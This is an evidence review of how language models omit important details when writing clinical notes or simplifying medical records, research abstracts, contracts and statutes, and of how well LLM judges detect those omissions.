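They attribute this to the use of open questions such as "Is anything missing?", which don't specify what the judge should look for. If a note lists nifedipine as one of the patient's medications, the judge can search the transcript for it, but if the note leaves out an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, the judge must first realize that clindamycin matters.

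### Listing the facts and checking each one

Fox and colleagues built a multi-step method that asks much easier questions, such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" Trienes and colleagues' reversed check did something similar for simplified abstracts. In Fox and colleagues' method, one model call lists the important facts in the transcript, a second removes weak items and grades how serious it would be to omit each of the others, and further calls check whether each fact appears in the note.

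The list of facts alone accounted for about a third of the improvement. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its discrimination on omissions rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of the method, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.79.

How the method combines the verdicts also affects how many omissions it catches. One missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average, so notes with an omission still contained 92.9% of the listed facts on average, compared with 95.3% for clean notes. Fox and colleagues therefore flagged a note if any fact graded as critical was missing. On a test set of 131 notes with omissions, this rule caught 20.6%, while a cutoff on the average caught 7.6% at the same rate of false alarms.

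The second method uses a single prompt that GEPA generated in an earlier search. With this prompt, the judge lists the facts in the transcript and then checks the note for each one. The prompt did poorly at first because the judge had to answer without reasoning first. Once the judge could reason, it gave most clean notes a perfect 10, so the researchers could flag any note that scored lower. They ran the judge three times on each note and took the majority verdict.

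| Judge | Discrimination: added or altered content | Discrimination: omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, asked once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, asked once | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness, scored, asked eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Multi-step method | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
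| Single prompt with room to reason | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Suppose 150 of a clinic's 1,000 notes lack an important fact. At these rates, both methods would miss most of them. The multi-step method would find 37 and wrongly flag 23 of the other 850 notes, while the single prompt would find 55 and wrongly flag 53.

The multi-step method costs about 45 cents a note, roughly ten times as much as the single prompt, but it identifies the missing fact, whereas the single prompt gives only a number. It is weak at detecting added or altered content, since an invented statement doesn't remove anything from the list. A hospital using it would need a second judge to look for inventions.

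It is less clear that the single prompt's wording explains the result. An ordinary judge allowed the same amount of reasoning told the pairs apart equally well (0.67). Fox and colleagues did not test whether the ordinary judge's scores could also have provided a usable cutoff.

The multi-step method may also have an advantage because it starts by listing the facts in the transcript, as the researchers did when they created the test. It might therefore succeed by recovering their list. Fox and colleagues reply that a cruder fact-by-fact judge, with different prompts and a list from a different model, discriminated about as well. That result answers much of the objection, though the same team built both judges and the test.

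### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

In the clean clinical notes, 32% of the listed facts appeared in more than one place. For example, someone could delete a penicillin allergy from the allergy section and still leave "avoid penicillin because of allergy" in the plan.

Fox and colleagues tested 57 cases in which the main statement was missing but a full restatement remained. The multi-step method flagged none of them. The single prompt flagged four (7%), about the same rate at which it flagged clean notes.

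In 55 of the 61 cases in the full collection, the surviving statement was under a different heading. A doctor who checks only the allergy section before prescribing would miss it. Whether this counts as a failure is debatable, since a doctor who reads the whole note would still find the information. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately.

This problem is wider in real notes, because researchers first have to decide what the notes should contain. Fox and colleagues tested the multi-step method and the single prompt on 261 notes from the census. The multi-step method flagged 52% of the notes with a verified omission and 22% of the notes with no error recorded in the census. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that were rejected under the census's strict criteria. After the researchers adjusted the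 cutoff, the single prompt flagged 32% of the notes with a verified omission and 5% of those with no recorded error.

Others may be facts that the scribe was right to leave out. The benchmark tests whether a note keeps the facts in a transcript, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that a concise note may properly omit some of them. Their model's lists were also somewhat longer than the ones they wrote by hand. No outside clinician has confirmed that the removed facts belonged in the notes, so a low detection rate doesn't directly measure harm.

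The researchers also have a commercial interest in the result. They work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, and they recommend a method they designed. One of them did most of the clinical checking. They released the paired notes, prompts and judgments, so others can repeat the tests on the benchmark, but they withheld the commercial scribes' notes because of the products' terms of service.

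### The same record summarized for a woman and a man

Some omissions can be found only by comparing two summaries. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), a London School of Economics study, used descriptions of the care needs of 617 older people in London. A model rewrote each description, changing only the person's gender, and four models then summarized both versions.

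Llama 3, from Meta, treated men and women alike on every measure, but summaries by Google's Gemma used about 5% more words related to physical health for men than for women, and 8% more related to mental health. In one summary, Gemma wrote that a man had gone into hospital after a fall and been treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". For a woman with the same record, it described these conditions as "subsequent health complications".

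Gemma was mostly leaving out or blurring the women's conditions, not inventing illnesses for the men. Rickman searched the records and all the models' summaries for 54 medical terms. Only 18 diagnoses in the summaries were missing from the records, far too few to explain the difference.

Someone checking only the woman's summary could easily miss this, because the record supports "health complications". Only the man's summary shows that the model could have been more specific.

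Councils allocate care according to need, so Rickman warns that such summaries could lead to women receiving less care. The study did not track care decisions, and a social worker who meets the person may correct a misleading first impression. The models were small and date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current products. But the contrast with Llama 3 shows that summarizing does not have to produce this bias.

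### Whether brevity is the cause

None of these studies isolates the effect of asking for a shorter note. The census comes closest, because one product generated two versions of each note, one from a short template and one from a detailed template. The short notes averaged 0.46 verified errors and the detailed ones 0.45, and both versions sometimes omitted the clinician's diagnosis. These figures count all errors, so they could hide a small difference in omissions.

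Anderson and colleagues' results at first suggest a stronger connection:

| Scribe | Average words per note | Key details omitted |
|---|---|---|
| E | 271 | 34.1% |
| A | 446 | 13.3% |
| B | 491 | 17.9% |
| D | 495 | 18.7% |
| C | 516 | 17.3% |

Scribe E wrote by far the shortest notes and omitted the most, but the scribe with the next shortest notes omitted the least. Scribe E was also the only free product and misstated more than three times as many details as any other, so its omissions may reflect a worse product rather than shorter notes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (2026) describes a study in which scribe use was associated with shorter notes, and cautions that this could mean either efficiency or lost content.

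Models can omit information even when they aren't explicitly asked to be brief. Kernberg and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 only for a clinical note in a standard format, and 86% of its errors were omissions. Rickman tried six length limits for the summaries and found that the limit had no significant effect on the difference in tone between summaries about men and those about women, but did not measure whether shorter summaries left out more overall.

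The studies provide even less evidence about helpfulness training, since none of them compared the same model before and after it. Some omissions begin before the model writes anything. In *Ambient scribe in general practice* (2026), the scribe's notes were generally longer than the doctors' own but recorded fewer symptoms, partly because the doctors had not described their examinations aloud in enough detail. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record simulated patients' medicines. The scribe got 36 of 2,160 details wrong and missed 10, and Fox and colleagues report that adding video removed almost all the omissions that occurred with sound alone.

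## Medical records and research rewritten for patients

Unlike a clinician reviewing a scribe's note, a patient reading a simplified hospital record often can't check it for errors, because the original was too hard to follow. Discharge summaries describe a hospital stay and the treatment to follow, and doctors write them mainly for other doctors. But American and German patients are entitled to see them, and several research groups have used language models to rewrite them for patients.

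### Discharge summaries at a sixth-grade level

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language* (2024), Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 50 discharge summaries from NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York. GPT-4 is now long out of date, so the error rates in the study are only of historical interest, but the way the team wrote the prompt is still instructive. Physicians refined it through hundreds of versions over six weeks, aiming for a one-page summary that a patient could read at a sixth-grade level.

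| Average per summary | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 1,520 | 338 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 11.0 | 6.2 |
| Understandability score | 13% | 81% |

Two physicians who had helped develop the prompt scored understandability using a standard checklist that covers criteria such as clarity and layout.

Twenty-five resident physicians compared the rewritten summaries with the originals. Two physicians reviewed each summary, for a total of 100 reviews. They rated the summary completely correct in 54 reviews, and in 56 they found all eight required elements complete, including the diagnoses and the course of the stay. Procedures were the weakest element. Physicians marked the description incomplete in 17 of the 43 reviews that noted a procedure.

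The two physicians reading each summary agreed only 48% of the time on whether it was completely correct. Chance would produce about the same agreement at these rates, so the figure of 54 is a rough estimate.

The other 46 reviews reported an inaccuracy. Zaretsky and colleagues classed 24 of these as omissions, 4 as inventions and 18 as other errors. The physicians saw a possible safety risk in 18 of the 46. Only one of those 18 involved an invention, so the other 17 must have involved omissions or other errors.

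The invented statement was that the patient had come to hospital because of chest pain, which the original did not mention. One of the risky omissions was of nausea and vomiting as reasons for coming, along with two scan findings. In another case, the new text said that doctors "gave water pills for heart problems". The patient had only gone back to their usual tablets, but the wording could suggest treatment for heart failure.

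Zaretsky and colleagues worried more about made-up information than about omissions, because a patient can still look up what was left out in the original. But the original scores only 13% for understandability, so looking there is of limited help.

They attribute much of the omission to their own prompt, which they had tuned for readability. Limits on sentence and document length make it hard to describe a complicated illness fully. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test a less restrictive prompt on the same records. Some of the missing 1,200 words were probably repetition, which is common in hospital notes.

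### One section at a time

In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, Rust, Frings and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of asking GPT-4o to simplify 20 German cardiology summaries from nine hospitals. In one version, they entered the whole text and asked the model to explain it in simple language. In the other, they entered the diagnoses, the account of the stay, the medicines and the recommendations one after another in a single chat. Twelve physicians assessed the results, giving 60 ratings for each method.

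| | Original | Whole text at once | Section by section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 287 | 382 | 866 |
| School grade (Vienna formula) | 13.9 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Ratings of "correct" | – | 85% | 80% |
| Ratings of "complete" | – | 78% | 92% |
| Ratings of "harmless" | – | 83% | 88% |
| Ratings of "comprehensible for patients" | – | 88% | 97% |

The difference in completeness narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). With only 20 summaries, and one run of each prompt per summary, the experiment could easily miss a real difference or exaggerate a small one. But the physicians' comments also suggest that the model leaves out more when it receives the whole text at once. Missing doses, which Rust and colleagues consider perhaps the most critical fault, occurred only in that condition.

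The more complete version was also easier to read, although it was three times as long as the original. Some physicians thought the length might put patients off, and a longer text has more room for mistakes. Correctness fell from 85% to 80%, but that is a difference of only three ratings. It is also unclear whether splitting the text itself helped, because nobody tried a prompt asking for an 866-word explanation of the whole summary, which might have done as well.

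Some errors were unrelated to length. GPT-4o presented an old diagnosis as current, and a physician objected: "2 vessels WERE blocked, not ARE blocked." The researchers had removed dates to protect patients' privacy, which may have caused the confusion. Other wording was too vague, such as "a different heartbeat" for atrial flutter, a specific heart rhythm disorder.

Another remedy is to mark the important details before the model sees them. In *Improving Large Language Models’ Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes*, Dehkordi, Perl and colleagues (2025) used a vocabulary of cardiology terms to highlight details automatically in 15 discharge notes. GPT-4o's summaries of the highlighted notes were 96% complete on average, 8 percentage points higher than its summaries of the plain notes. The summary of the highlighted note was more complete in 13 of the 15 cases. These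 summaries were a first step toward sixth-grade text, which the researchers had not yet produced. The method also doesn't highlight details that are missing from the vocabulary.

### Prompt rules that protect uncertainty

Ayadi and colleagues used menstrual-health records that were lists of readings, not prose like discharge summaries. A program generated 500 one-day records using published findings about the cycle. For example, a poor night's sleep raised the simulated heart rate by 4 to 8 beats a minute. The program then hid some of the readings, as if the user tracked only a few things, so a careful summary would need to mention the gaps.

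Three models, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B and the small Phi-4-mini, summarized every record under three prompts, producing 4,500 summaries. The base prompt asked for a "friendly, patient-facing health summary using simple language". The second told the model to be highly precise and set five rules:

- Make only claims that the record supports.
- Use cautious wording when confidence is low or data are missing.
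- Don't suggest a diagnosis.
- Keep important qualifiers and trends.
- Be supportive without causing panic or giving too much reassurance.

The third prompt kept these rules and added up to three plain definitions of medical terms.

Ayadi and colleagues looked for five kinds of "semantic drift", their name for changes of meaning between the record and the summary. The first is an unsupported claim, such as a statement about heart rate variability when the record contains only temperatures. The second is presenting something uncertain as certain. The third is an unsupported diagnosis, such as suggesting endometriosis based on mild cramps. The fourth is omission, and the fifth is a tone that alarms or reassures without good reason. The table gives averages across the three models.

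| Measure | Friendly prompt | Rules | Rules and definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims without support | 24.2% | 18.8% | 17.8% |
| Uncertain matters stated as definite | 29.7% | 26.3% | 24.8% |
| Summaries with an unsupported diagnosis | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Important fields omitted | 22.0% | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Tone (0 = reassuring, 1 = alarming) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 8.6 | 10.6 | 11.0 |

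The rules made the summaries more faithful to the records but about two school grades harder to read. Adding definitions had a smaller effect. The increase in grade level may be partly misleading, because the readability formula counts a long medical term as difficult even if a definition follows it.

The averages hide differences between models. GPT-4o omitted 21.9% of the important fields under the friendly prompt and 13.0% with rules and definitions, while Phi-4-mini's rate rose from 26.4% to 28.6%. Ayadi and colleagues suspect some of Phi-4-mini's omissions were false alarms, because it often explained readings instead of restating them. The software that looked for diagnoses first reported a large increase under the rules because it mistakenly classed pregnancy as a disease, and summaries that explain fertility tend to mention pregnancy. The table excludes those mentions.

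Summaries written with rules and definitions stated a smaller share of claims about uncertain matters as definite, but they may have contained more overconfident statements in total. The share was about a sixth lower than under the friendly prompt, while the average number of such claims more than doubled, from 1.17 to 2.70 per summary. By a rough calculation, a patient would have read about 0.7 overconfident statements per summary instead of 0.35.

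One record, which a program had picked as typical, shows a gap in the measures. It included a note from the simulated user that read, "Feeling a bit off today, probably just mentally drained". All three models passed this on when given the friendly prompt or the rules alone, but left it out when given both rules and definitions. GPT-4o wrote instead that the lack of reported symptoms "may indicate that you are feeling well overall".

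The word "may" is enough to pass the check for cautious wording, and the omission measure doesn't cover the note. So the summary could lose the user's own account of the day without scoring worse on either measure. A single record can't show how often this happens.

The experiment is unusually relevant to the question of helpfulness because the models stayed the same and only the instructions changed. Asking for a friendly, simple summary produced less faithful text than asking for precision under explicit rules. But the second prompt differed in many ways, including dropping the request for "simple language" while still requiring text that a layperson could read. Some of the rise in reading grade may come from that change and not from preserving uncertainty. Testing a prompt with the same rules and a sixth-grade target would help separate the two effects. None of this shows whether helpfulness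 training has similar effects.

The study also used partly synthetic records that no clinician reviewed. Ayadi and colleagues have not checked the automatic measures they used against human judgment, and the three models were not the newest available.

### Research abstracts in everyday language

Human ratings are available for a related task. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes two rounds of a contest in which teams rewrote medical abstracts for the public, sentence by sentence. In the 2024 round, experts rated 19 entries on 400 abstracts for accuracy, completeness, simplicity and brevity, and the organizers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the three entries with the highest averages, followed by the one rated most complete.

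| Entry | Accuracy | Completeness | Simplicity | Brevity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UM 2 | 93.1 | 81.2 | 92.3 | 87.6 | 88.5 |
| um_fhs 2 | 94.5 | 85.9 | 89.1 | 79.3 | 87.2 |
| ntu_nlp 3 | 94.0 | 86.8 | 88.6 | 65.9 | 83.8 |
| UAmsterdam 2 | 97.7 | 94.7 | 48.8 | 69.1 | 77.6 |

The three leading entries scored 2 to 11 points lower for completeness than for simplicity. The winner ranked 16th of 19 for completeness, but won because simplicity and brevity made up half of the average. *Enhancing Accessibility of Medical Texts through Large Language Model-Driven Plain Language Adaptation* (Chang, Huang and Chen, 2026), by a team that took part, found that models without extra training on this task tended to oversimplify.

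However, only two other entries scored lower for completeness than for simplicity, while the remaining 14 scored lower for simplicity. Across individual abstracts, completeness and simplicity were not strongly related. In the 2023 round, the best system scored slightly higher than human writers for completeness (98.7 to 96.2) and slightly lower for simplicity (91.5 to 93.6).

The conflict was clearer in a second task, in which systems replaced or explained single terms. Experts rated five entries, and all five scored lower for completeness than for simplicity. Briefer replacements tended to be less complete. The task allowed systems to replace a term with a broader one, such as "lab test" for "nucleic acid amplification test". That is reasonable when the type of test doesn't matter to the sentence, but the system has to determine whether it does.

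In the contest, SARI, the score that compares a simplification with human references, was among the measures that agreed least with the experts. This was true even though the organizers had four human versions of every abstract in the 2023 test set, far more than most researchers can get.

*Making Knowledge Accessible* (Githinji, Melliou and colleagues, 2025) compared Mistral Small 3 and Qwen 2.5 with human writers on 750 abstracts that teams in the contest had used for training.

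| | Human writers | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length relative to the original | 109% | 83% | 85% |
| Similarity to the original (BERTScore) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Vocabulary match with the original | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 12.7 | 11.8 | 11.5 |
| Dale-Chall grade | 9.4 | 12.3 | 12.4 |

The prompt prohibited summarizing, but both models shortened the text by about a sixth, while the human writers lengthened it. The models' versions, which have shorter sentences, score as easier to read on the Flesch-Kincaid formula. But on Dale-Chall, which checks words against a list of 3,000 familiar ones, the human versions score about three grades lower than the models'. The human writers may have used their extra words to explain terms.

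Mistral's rewrites were as similar to the originals as the human writers' were and kept more of the original vocabulary, so Githinji and colleagues consider it the more careful of the two models. Qwen replaced more words, and its rewrites were less similar to the originals. But a model can raise its similarity score by leaving difficult words unchanged, which doesn't help a patient. Mistral's output also described its edits as mostly keeping the original wording, apart from replacing jargon, or leaving out superfluous details. Nobody rated whether readers needed those details, and an average similarity of 0.91 doesn't show whether they did.

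### When the reading grade becomes the goal

Hospitals and charities also publish leaflets for patients, which American medical organizations recommend writing at a sixth-grade level or below. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* (Krenn, Loder and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies in which language models simplified such materials. All 31 measured readability and 20 examined the content in some way, but only one rated omissions.

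The models usually lowered the reading grade, though often by less than the prompt requested. GPT-4 reached a sixth-grade target in 8 of 12 attempts and a fifth-grade target in 2 of 7. Reported accuracy ranged from 48% to 100%, but this range combines very different measures and reflects how researchers checked content more than how often models got it wrong. The lowest figure comes from one study's ratings of whether Gemini's leaflets were accurate or suitable. Many of the other studies found no factual errors.

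Better readability scores did not reliably mean that the text was easier to understand. In the four studies where Krenn and colleagues could compare the two, GPT-4 improved readability scores in all nine analyses, but experts considered the result understandable in only three of six. The experts also had to guess whether patients would understand the text, since none of the 31 studies tested this with laypeople.

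*Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (Kafle, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes MediClear, a system that answers questions about diabetes using material from health organizations and calculates the reading grade of each answer. If the grade is above 6, it prompts the model to shorten sentences or replace difficult words, and it tries up to three times. Across 30 questions, the average grade fell from 7.1 to 4.3, and 29 answers met the target.

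MediClear draws on reliable sources, but its automatic check covers only readability, so a retry could remove an exception and still pass. Its prompt also lists about 30 standard replacements, including "blood sugar test" for "glycated haemoglobin". Glycated haemoglobin reflects average blood sugar over two to three months, but a patient might take "blood sugar test" to mean a finger-prick reading at home. Ten people rated the answers for ease, trustworthiness and satisfaction, but they had no way to mark an answer down for a distinction lost before they saw it. In 45 of 49 responses, they said they would use the system again.

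### What readers take from the text

A complete record also fails to inform a patient who can't understand it. A fair test of a simplified text compares what people learn from it with what they learn from the original.

In *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension*, Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026) had 48 people trained to play patients each read a German discharge letter and GPT-4's version of it, in random order. The letters concerned high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes or diabetic kidney disease. For each letter, physicians had listed 24 points that a patient would need to know to stay safe. The participants answered questions in their own words and could look back at the letter.

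| Safety points in the participants' answers | Original letter | GPT-4 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Fully stated | 38.5% | 45.7% |
| Partly stated | 26.7% | 30.0% |
| Not stated | 34.8% | 24.3% |

The gain was largest for medicines, where participants fully stated 66.9% of the points after reading the GPT-4 letter and 50.8% after reading the original. The original listed the drugs in a table, while the GPT-4 letter explained what each was for. Participants still missed 37.3% of the points about preventing complications after reading the GPT-4 letter. They rarely gave medically wrong answers with either letter.

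GPT-4 dropped 5 of the 72 safety points, and the main analysis excluded those points for both letters. This favors the simplified version, because readers could not have learned those points from it. Counting the five as missed raises the share of points that readers of the GPT-4 letter did not state from 24% to about 30%. If readers of the original missed the five as often as they missed other points, their share would stay at about 35%, and the GPT-4 letter's advantage would shrink by roughly half. Holderried and colleagues report that including all 72 points left the overall pattern unchanged.

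Readers understood simplified texts better in other experiments too. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, participants answered 62.2% of comprehension questions correctly after reading the original reports and 82.2% after reading simplified ones. Scores for discharge summaries rose from 61.8% to 88.7%. Scores for pathology reports rose least, from 51.3% to 61.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

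*Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* describes two studies in which readers scored higher on comprehension with GPT-4's letter than with a conventional one. The median scores were 4 and 2 among adults recruited online, and 4 and 3 among medical and nursing students. The researchers assigned people to a letter by whether their age was odd or even, which is less reliable than random assignment but unlikely to explain a difference this large.

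This is good evidence that simplification can help people more than omissions hurt them, at least with these texts. Less is known about people who are ill. The patient actors were healthy enough to take part in a study, and most of those whose education was recorded had a university degree. Frightened or exhausted patients would probably take in less from either letter. They might gain more from the simpler one, or be less likely to notice what it left out.

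Readers can also feel better informed without knowing more. In the experiments reported in *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations*, laypeople felt they understood explanations of treatments for insomnia and nicotine dependence better when the explanations were simplified. The researchers call for tests of actual knowledge. A text that drops a difficult exception could make readers feel they understand more because the difficult part is gone.

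### Possible harm and actual harm

The safety figures from the two discharge-summary studies are judgments about what might happen. No patient had acted on the summaries that physicians reviewed in Zaretsky and colleagues' study. In Rust and colleagues' study, some of the ratings that did not call a text harmless were neutral, so their total is not a count of dangerous texts.

In their comments about dangers, Rust and colleagues' physicians mentioned inaccurate or misleading statements seven times and insensitive wording another seven. Six comments concerned medicines and three concerned other missing details. In one example of insensitive wording, GPT-4o told a patient about "a small hole in your heart", an accurate description of a condition that is usually harmless.

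Whether such an error hurts anyone depends on what else the patient receives. At NYU Langone, instructions for patients came in a separate document, so patients would still have received them if the summary left them out. The risk is greater for someone who relies on the simplified text alone, particularly if it leaves out a dose. Patients can also misunderstand ordinary letters. Holderried and colleagues cite research in which about half of patients taking several medicines misinterpreted at least one dosage instruction.

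*Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for two randomized trials with neurosurgery patients in Dresden. Patients in the treatment groups will receive an everyday-language version of their medical documents before seeing the doctor, and the main question is whether the conversation improves. Medical staff will check each version first, so the trials will test a model together with a human reviewer, which is safer than a patient pasting a hospital letter into a chatbot.

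## Contracts, statutes and judgments in plain language

The wording of a contract or statute has legal effect because it determines who must pay, who may refuse and by what date. Someone who has read only a plain-language version must still comply with the original, and replacing a word with an ordinary synonym can make the two differ in meaning.

In everyday speech, "automobile" and "vehicle" mean much the same thing. In Quebec law, an automobile moves by mechanical force, while a vehicle moves by mechanical or human force, so a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette et al., *JUDGEBERT*, 2025). Suppose a home insurance policy does not pay for stolen vehicles, and a simplified version says it does not pay for stolen cars. The new sentence is true and easier to read, but the owner of a stolen bicycle would wrongly expect a payment.

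Beauchemin and colleagues therefore argue that legal simplifications should be judged on "legal meaning", which is how well the new text conveys the legal details and exceptions without misrepresenting the law. This is a stricter test than whether the text means roughly the same as the original.

### Five readers of the same insurance clause

To apply this definition, Beauchemin and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to simplify passages from Quebec's standard car and home insurance forms without changing their meaning. Five law students then compared 297 of the simplified passages with the originals.

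One passage in the home insurance form removes part of an exclusion "under the following conditions". GPT-4 Turbo's version, translated from the French, says "under certain conditions". The new wording no longer refers to the list of conditions, so readers learn that there are conditions but not where to find them.

The students scored each passage in two steps. First they chose a range: 7 to 10 if the simplification seemed accurate, 2 to 6 if it seemed imprecise, and 1 if it was plainly wrong. They then started from the top of that range and took off a point for each error of four kinds:

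- **Hallucination:** the new text adds a fact, such as cover for a risk that the clause does not mention.
- **Omission:** the new text leaves out an essential fact, such as the maximum amount the insurer will pay.
- **Inconsistency:** the new text uses two words for one legal term, for example by switching between "automobile" and "vehicle".
- **Confusion:** the new text contradicts the clause, for example about how soon the customer must report a claim.

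This method can be lenient. If a student considers a simplification accurate overall but notices that the maximum payment is missing, the simplification still scores 9 out of 10. Replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" throughout a text creates no inconsistency, so it lowers the score only if the student objects to it for another reason.

The students also disagreed widely, giving the same score only about 26% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on the same scale as kappa, was 0.10, little better than chance. Three of the students often gave a 10, while the other two were much more willing to give a 1.

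Beauchemin and colleagues see this as a sign of how open legal wording is to interpretation, and say that only a court could settle whether two clauses have the same effect. The set-up probably contributed too, because the students had at most five minutes per passage and did not see the rest of the contract, where a lawyer would look for definitions and exclusions.

The researchers next trained a small French language model, also called JUDGEBERT, to predict the average of the five scores. Its predictions correlated at 0.74 with the students' averages, compared with 0.46 for BERTScore and −0.05 for QuestEval, two general measures of the kind used for summaries. Most of the other measures were built for English, which put them at a disadvantage.

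A second version reached 0.97, but much of that improvement came from an easier test. Beauchemin and colleagues had added pairs of identical sentences and pairs of unrelated ones, which almost any measure can tell apart. BERTScore rose from 0.46 to 0.94 on the enlarged test with no further training. The extra pairs did fix a basic fault in the first version, which had failed to give identical sentences a perfect score or unrelated ones a zero.

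Even a perfect predictor of these averages would have limited use. If three students give a clause 10 and two give it 1, the average is 6.4, which is far from every student's score. A policyholder would want to know what the two students who gave it 1 had noticed.

Larger collections of examples may improve simplifications. *Decode the Law* (Rabbani, Roy et al., 2026) assembled more than 6,000 pairs of original and simplified legal passages. Models trained further on these pairs produced better simplifications and kept the facts more consistent than models that only received instructions. But the study measured this with ROUGE, SARI, BERTScore and a hallucination detector, so the result is weak evidence that the models kept exceptions. *Towards Clear, Simple, and Inclusive Legal Language* (Zimina-Poirot et al., 2025) studied a series of authentic examples and concluded that AI tools can simplify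 a legal text greatly but cannot take its legal implications into account.

### Vietnamese statutes explained to the public

In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, Le (2026) asked four models, all since superseded, to explain 60 whole articles of Vietnamese law in simple terms and give a practical example. Le chose 20 difficult articles each from the Penal Code, the Civil Code and the Land Law, including ones with several exceptions and conditions. Each model explained every article twice, which produced 480 explanations.

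Five law students rated the explanations for accuracy, and 253laypeople rated them for readability. The students also looked for nine kinds of error. Two students marked each explanation separately and agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.72) before the group settled the remaining differences. Agreement was much better than in the Quebec study, perhaps because it is easier to agree that a particular exception is missing than on a score out of ten. The comparison is loose, though, because the texts and the statistics differ.

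| | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Grok-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability (1 to 5) | 4.55 | 4.78 | 4.41 | 4.93 |
| Accuracy (1 to 5) | 3.78 | 4.71 | 4.65 | 4.39 |
| Core element omitted | 31 | 28 | 21 | 0 |
| Exception omitted | 22 | 19 | 23 | 21 |
| Information invented | 11 | 23 | 9 | 28 |
| Legal term misinterpreted | 23 | 41 | 34 | 0 |
| Oversimplification | 48 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
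| Cross-reference ignored | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-contradiction | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Irrelevant example | 4 | 13 | 18 | 22 |
| Example with a wrong conclusion | 29 | 39 | 24 | 18 |
| **All errors** | **168** | **196** | **141** | **89** |

GPT-4o's most common fault was oversimplification, which the students recorded 48 times in its 120 explanations. Le describes it as reducing rules with many conditions to simple and sometimes dangerously misleading maxims.

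Le concludes that models trade fidelity for readability, and that GPT-4o makes its text readable by oversimplifying. The table gives little support for this. Laypeople rated GPT-4o only third for readability and gave the highest rating to Grok-1, which made the fewest errors and never oversimplified.

Some of the results support Le's view. Grok-1 scored lower for accuracy than Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and, excluding Grok-1, the models with more readable output made more errors. But Claude 3 Opus ranked first for accuracy and second for readability, which is evidence against Le's view. Four models are too few to establish a pattern either way.

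Claude 3 Opus had both the best accuracy score and the most errors. Le attributes this to the model handling the simpler parts of each article well and failing on the hardest. The scoring method may also have contributed, because completeness made up only 30% of the accuracy score. An explanation with 3 out of 5 for completeness and top marks for everything else would still get 4.4.

The most troubling errors in the table are the missing exceptions. The models varied widely on most other errors, but each left out between 19 and 23 exceptions, or about one for every five or six explanations. The rate would presumably be lower for simpler laws. Laypeople rated the language, the structure and the usefulness of the examples, so a missing exception had no direct effect on their scores.

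Asking for an example also led to the most frequent error overall, with 110 cases, in which the example fitted the article but reached the wrong legal conclusion. A reader who skips the general rule and looks for a situation like their own could easily rely on such an example.

Le also suggests that training may be part of the explanation. Grok-1 may have had less training in safety and refusals, which left it freer to follow the source. GPT-4o's safety training may have pushed it toward short, neutral summaries, and Claude's helpfulness training may have encouraged it to draw conclusions that the law did not support.

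These are guesses, because Le did not compare any model before and after such training. Even if Le is right about GPT-4o, its oversimplifications would come from training for safety rather than for helpfulness.

### The outcome of a case without the reasons

People often read about a judgment to learn how a court would treat their own situation. The result alone doesn't tell them, because their situation may differ on the point that decided the case.

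*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean test of language models for use in courts, includes a summary of a 2002 Supreme Court of Korea decision that held a mortgage contract void because the plaintiff lacked the mental capacity to make it. The summary reports the holding correctly but omits the lower court's reasoning, the Supreme Court's answer to it and the evidence about the plaintiff's capacity.

As part of that answer, the Supreme Court explained why appearing in person and signing the contract did not prove that the plaintiff understood it. The summary omits this explanation, which a family whose relative had signed something similar would need to know.

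The researchers prepared the summary themselves to test whether models would notice the fault. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, accepted the summary as accurate. The test doesn't measure how often models write such summaries.

The 13 models in the test were right 60.0% of the time on average when the fault in a summary was an omission, and 86.3% of the time when it was invented content. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 58.2% in both cases. Fox and colleagues found a similar gap when models checked clinical notes.

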